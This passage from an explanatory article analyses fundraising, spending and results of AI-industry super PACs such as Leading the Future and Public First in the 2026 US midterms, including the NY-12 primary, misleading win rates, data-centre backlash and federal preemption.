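| Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| $125 million | What the whole network said it raised in the second half of 2025 |
| $50.3 million | What the lead super PAC reported for the same period |
| Over $140 million | What the whole network said it had raised by April 2026 |
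| $75.5 million | What the lead super PAC reported up to 31 March 2026 |
| $37.6 million | What the network's super PACs spent for or against candidates for Congress |

The main reason is that the announced totals include nonprofits (NOTUS, 2026). A nonprofit such as Build American AI can run ads that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI. If the ads avoid phrases like "vote for" and "defeat", the nonprofit only has to tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised.

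Including outside donations to the other super PACs, the reported total for 2025 is about $51 million, which leaves about $74 million unexplained in the filings. The network said it had $70 million in cash at the end of the year, while its super PACs reported about $50 million. The nonprofit may have held the other $20 million. If so, the network had either spent the remaining $54 million or not yet received it.

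At least some of the announced total was probably pledges. Between January and April that total rose by about $15 million, but the lead super PAC reported $25 million in new donations, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). If both announcements were accurate, the network had already counted about $10 million of those donations before receiving them.

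Citation Needed puts the super PACs' combined fundraising at $80.8 million, but that total counts some money twice, because $5 million of Think Big's $5.5 million came from the lead committee. Donors gave the super PACs about $76 million.

The filings also reveal little about who receives the money. In May the watchdog Campaign Legal Center complained to the election commission that American Mission and Think Big were hiding their suppliers behind shell companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that each committee paid one new Delaware company for everything from ad production to consulting. The two companies received $38.7 million in total. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The commission doesn't have enough members to act on the complaint.

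### A method from the crypto industry

Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and shares a strategist with it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method. An industry raises a very large fund, then spends heavily against a few politicians who want to regulate it while giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties.

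The attacks are supposed to defeat their targets and persuade other politicians to drop their own bills for fear of being next. Deterrence is much cheaper, because one expensive campaign can frighten hundreds of legislators. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake said it was "thanks to our efforts". The head of the crypto exchange Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

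Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of the method. But other things also changed after 2024, including the president, so it is hard to know how much the super PACs contributed.

There are two reasons to expect the method to work less well for AI. Most voters have no strong opinion about crypto regulation, so the industry can punish a politician over it without provoking much reaction, but many people have opinions about AI. Crypto also had no wealthy opponent, whereas a candidate Leading the Future attacks can hope for money from Public First.

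Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, the only candidate for Congress it spent money against. It spent the other $29.4 million supporting candidates.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the state's RAISE Act and was running for an open seat in Manhattan. Josh Vlasto, a leader of Leading the Future, told CNBC that the network supports the RAISE Act. But it supports the act as weakened by Governor Hochul, and it opposed Bores largely because he had wanted a stricter law.

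By February 2026 the network had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic super PAC responded with $450,000 in support of him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the vote on 23 June the two networks had spent $21.3 million on Bores, by Sledge's count. About $8.2 million of this was against him, so about $13.1 million was for him.

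Other totals are higher. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts Public First's share at about $15 million and all outside spending on the race at more than $40 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a figure in between, which probably includes spending by other groups with crypto or AI money. White's figures for the three most expensive contests imply about the same amount for this one.

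Leading the Future objected to Bores's record on AI, but some of its advertisements attacked him for working at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration agency ICE. That charge is damaging in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, but it was strange coming from Leading the Future, since a Palantir co-founder helped fund the network. Bores says he left Palantir because of its work for ICE. The choice of subject suggests the network didn't expect these voters to turn against a candidate over AI regulation.

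Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10%.

The $8.2 million spent against Bores may not be why he lost to Lasher. Lasher had the support of Hochul, his former boss, and of Jerry Nadler, the congressman who was retiring from the seat. Bores's supporters also spent about $1.60 for every dollar that Leading the Future spent against him. The attack may even have helped Bores, because it made a little-known state legislator nationally famous and brought in Public First's money. Bores told The Intercept that all this money made AI a more prominent issue.

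The four-point margin was small enough that the advertising could have decided the race, but nobody can rerun it without the ads to find out. Comparing many races wouldn't fully isolate the ads' effect, because super PACs often choose to spend on races that are already close.

The result is also little guide to what voters think of AI regulation, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too and people who wanted strict rules could vote for either man. If Leading the Future wanted one fewer supporter of regulation in Congress, it got very little for its money. It might still have frightened other politicians. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that future candidates would be afraid to support AI safety, and Carson said in July that he was seeing more AI bills in Congress, though he has an interest in saying so.

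### Why win rates mislead

By early July both networks had strong records. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

Public First won 91% of the races it spent money on. But about two-thirds of its spending, some $13 million out of about $20 million, went to supporting Bores, who lost.

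A group can also get a high win rate by backing candidates who would probably win anyway. Suppose it supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and four who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect about 41 wins out of 44, a rate of 94%. A fairer test would be whether more of its candidates won than forecasters had expected.

The Fairshake network said it backed the winner in 92% of its races in the 2026 elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the network won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

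AI groups also spent money on safe seats. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) found that none of the major crypto or AI networks supported an underdog. White thinks donations to safe candidates are meant to buy or reward loyalty, as well as improve the win rate. A member of Congress who was certain to win may still remember who helped, so this money could influence laws without changing an election.

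### The November results

Both networks spent much less on the general election than on the primaries. They spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races, although it had $34 million in the bank, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

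This is partly ordinary strategy. Most congressional seats are safe for one party, so the primary decides who gets them, and money has more effect in primaries because fewer people vote. But that doesn't explain why Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike data centres and AI. Public First said its rival's biggest backers were "walking away". Leading the Future didn't answer The Intercept's questions.

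Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. The table lists some of the best-documented races involving AI groups and excludes crypto money. Some of the spending was in the primaries.

| Race | What AI groups spent | Who won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: about $5 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Florida 25th, House | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz |
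| Montana 1st, House | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Sam Forstag (Democrat) |
| North Carolina 1st, House | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican); Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Colorado 8th, House | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Alabama 2nd, House | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
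| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts |
| Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, Senate | Mainly Alliance for a Better Future: about $2 million for four Republicans | Four Democrats |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of these races, and Public First did in two. But party explains the results better than AI money does. Every Republican in the table except Ricketts lost, whichever network had supported them, and Leading the Future's only winner was a Democrat. Democrats also won the Texas Senate race, for which *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists crypto money but no AI money.

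The South Carolina race is the best evidence that AI money can hurt a candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes Graham as the industry's biggest bet in a competitive general election race. Her opponent, Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham might have lost anyway in such a good year for Democrats, but the nickname suggests Andrews expected an association with data centers to hurt Graham with voters.

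Reports that combine the two industries make AI's losses look larger than they were. The day after the election, White tallied spending in 12 competitive races and found that crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending in Ohio, where Brown won a return to the Senate. Outside Ohio, the groups spent more on the winning side than on the losing side.

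AI groups also appear to have favoured Democrats, by $50.2 million to $28.8 million. Most of that difference comes from Manhattan, where money for and against Bores could only help one Democrat or another. Without the $21.3 million spent on him, the AI groups divided their money almost equally between the parties. Leading the Future, by contrast, spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats.

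Several of the Republicans Public First backed lost, so it gave the super PACs too much credit when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future's stated aims were partly longer-term, and in July its spokesman talked of building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Its wins by safe candidates count for something by that standard, but nobody will know how much until those candidates vote on an AI bill.

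### Data centres and public opinion

Voters could also express their opinion about AI more directly on the same day. Stan reports that they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) says anger about data centres helped Democrats win.

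People can oppose a nearby data centre because of the noise, for example, without wanting the government to test frontier models. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation, it cited a more relevant poll, in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. That result doesn't show which kinds of regulation they want, such as licences for powerful models, protection for children or help for workers who lose their jobs.

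In another poll, about three-quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. The Guardrails Alliance, which commissioned the poll, has a reason to want politicians to believe the result. The finding also depends on voters knowing about the help, and few look up who paid for an advertisement, although Andrews made sure that voters in South Carolina knew.

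The disputes about extinction and about data centres have therefore become politically connected, although their arguments are different. Advocates of guardrails gain allies who care mostly about electricity bills. Those allies might lose interest if companies paid for the electricity, or they might prefer a ban on building data centres to any of the safety laws Amodei and Altman have proposed.

### What the new Congress may do

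The two networks disagree less about legislation than their advertising suggests. Vlasto wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denies that Leading the Future opposes state laws as such. Carson has fought preemption, but he told CNBC that it would be natural for Congress to pass a comprehensive federal law. Both want to protect children online. They mainly disagree about how strict the federal rules must be before Congress overrides the states.

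The election moved that bargain in Carson's direction. In July Steve Scalise, the House Republican majority leader, said that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but Republicans will lose their majority in January. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, said there was "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". He pointed out that many Democrats had recently supported a children's online safety bill that made its federal privacy standard a minimum that states could exceed, the arrangement Amodei wants for AI.

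A Democratic Congress can stop preemption on its own, but it can't easily pass strict rules because President Trump could veto them. Democrats would need either enough Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both houses required to override a veto, or a bill that Trump was willing to sign. He would probably ask for preemption in return for signing.

The members who write such a bill will also have to think about their next election. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of this election, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores.
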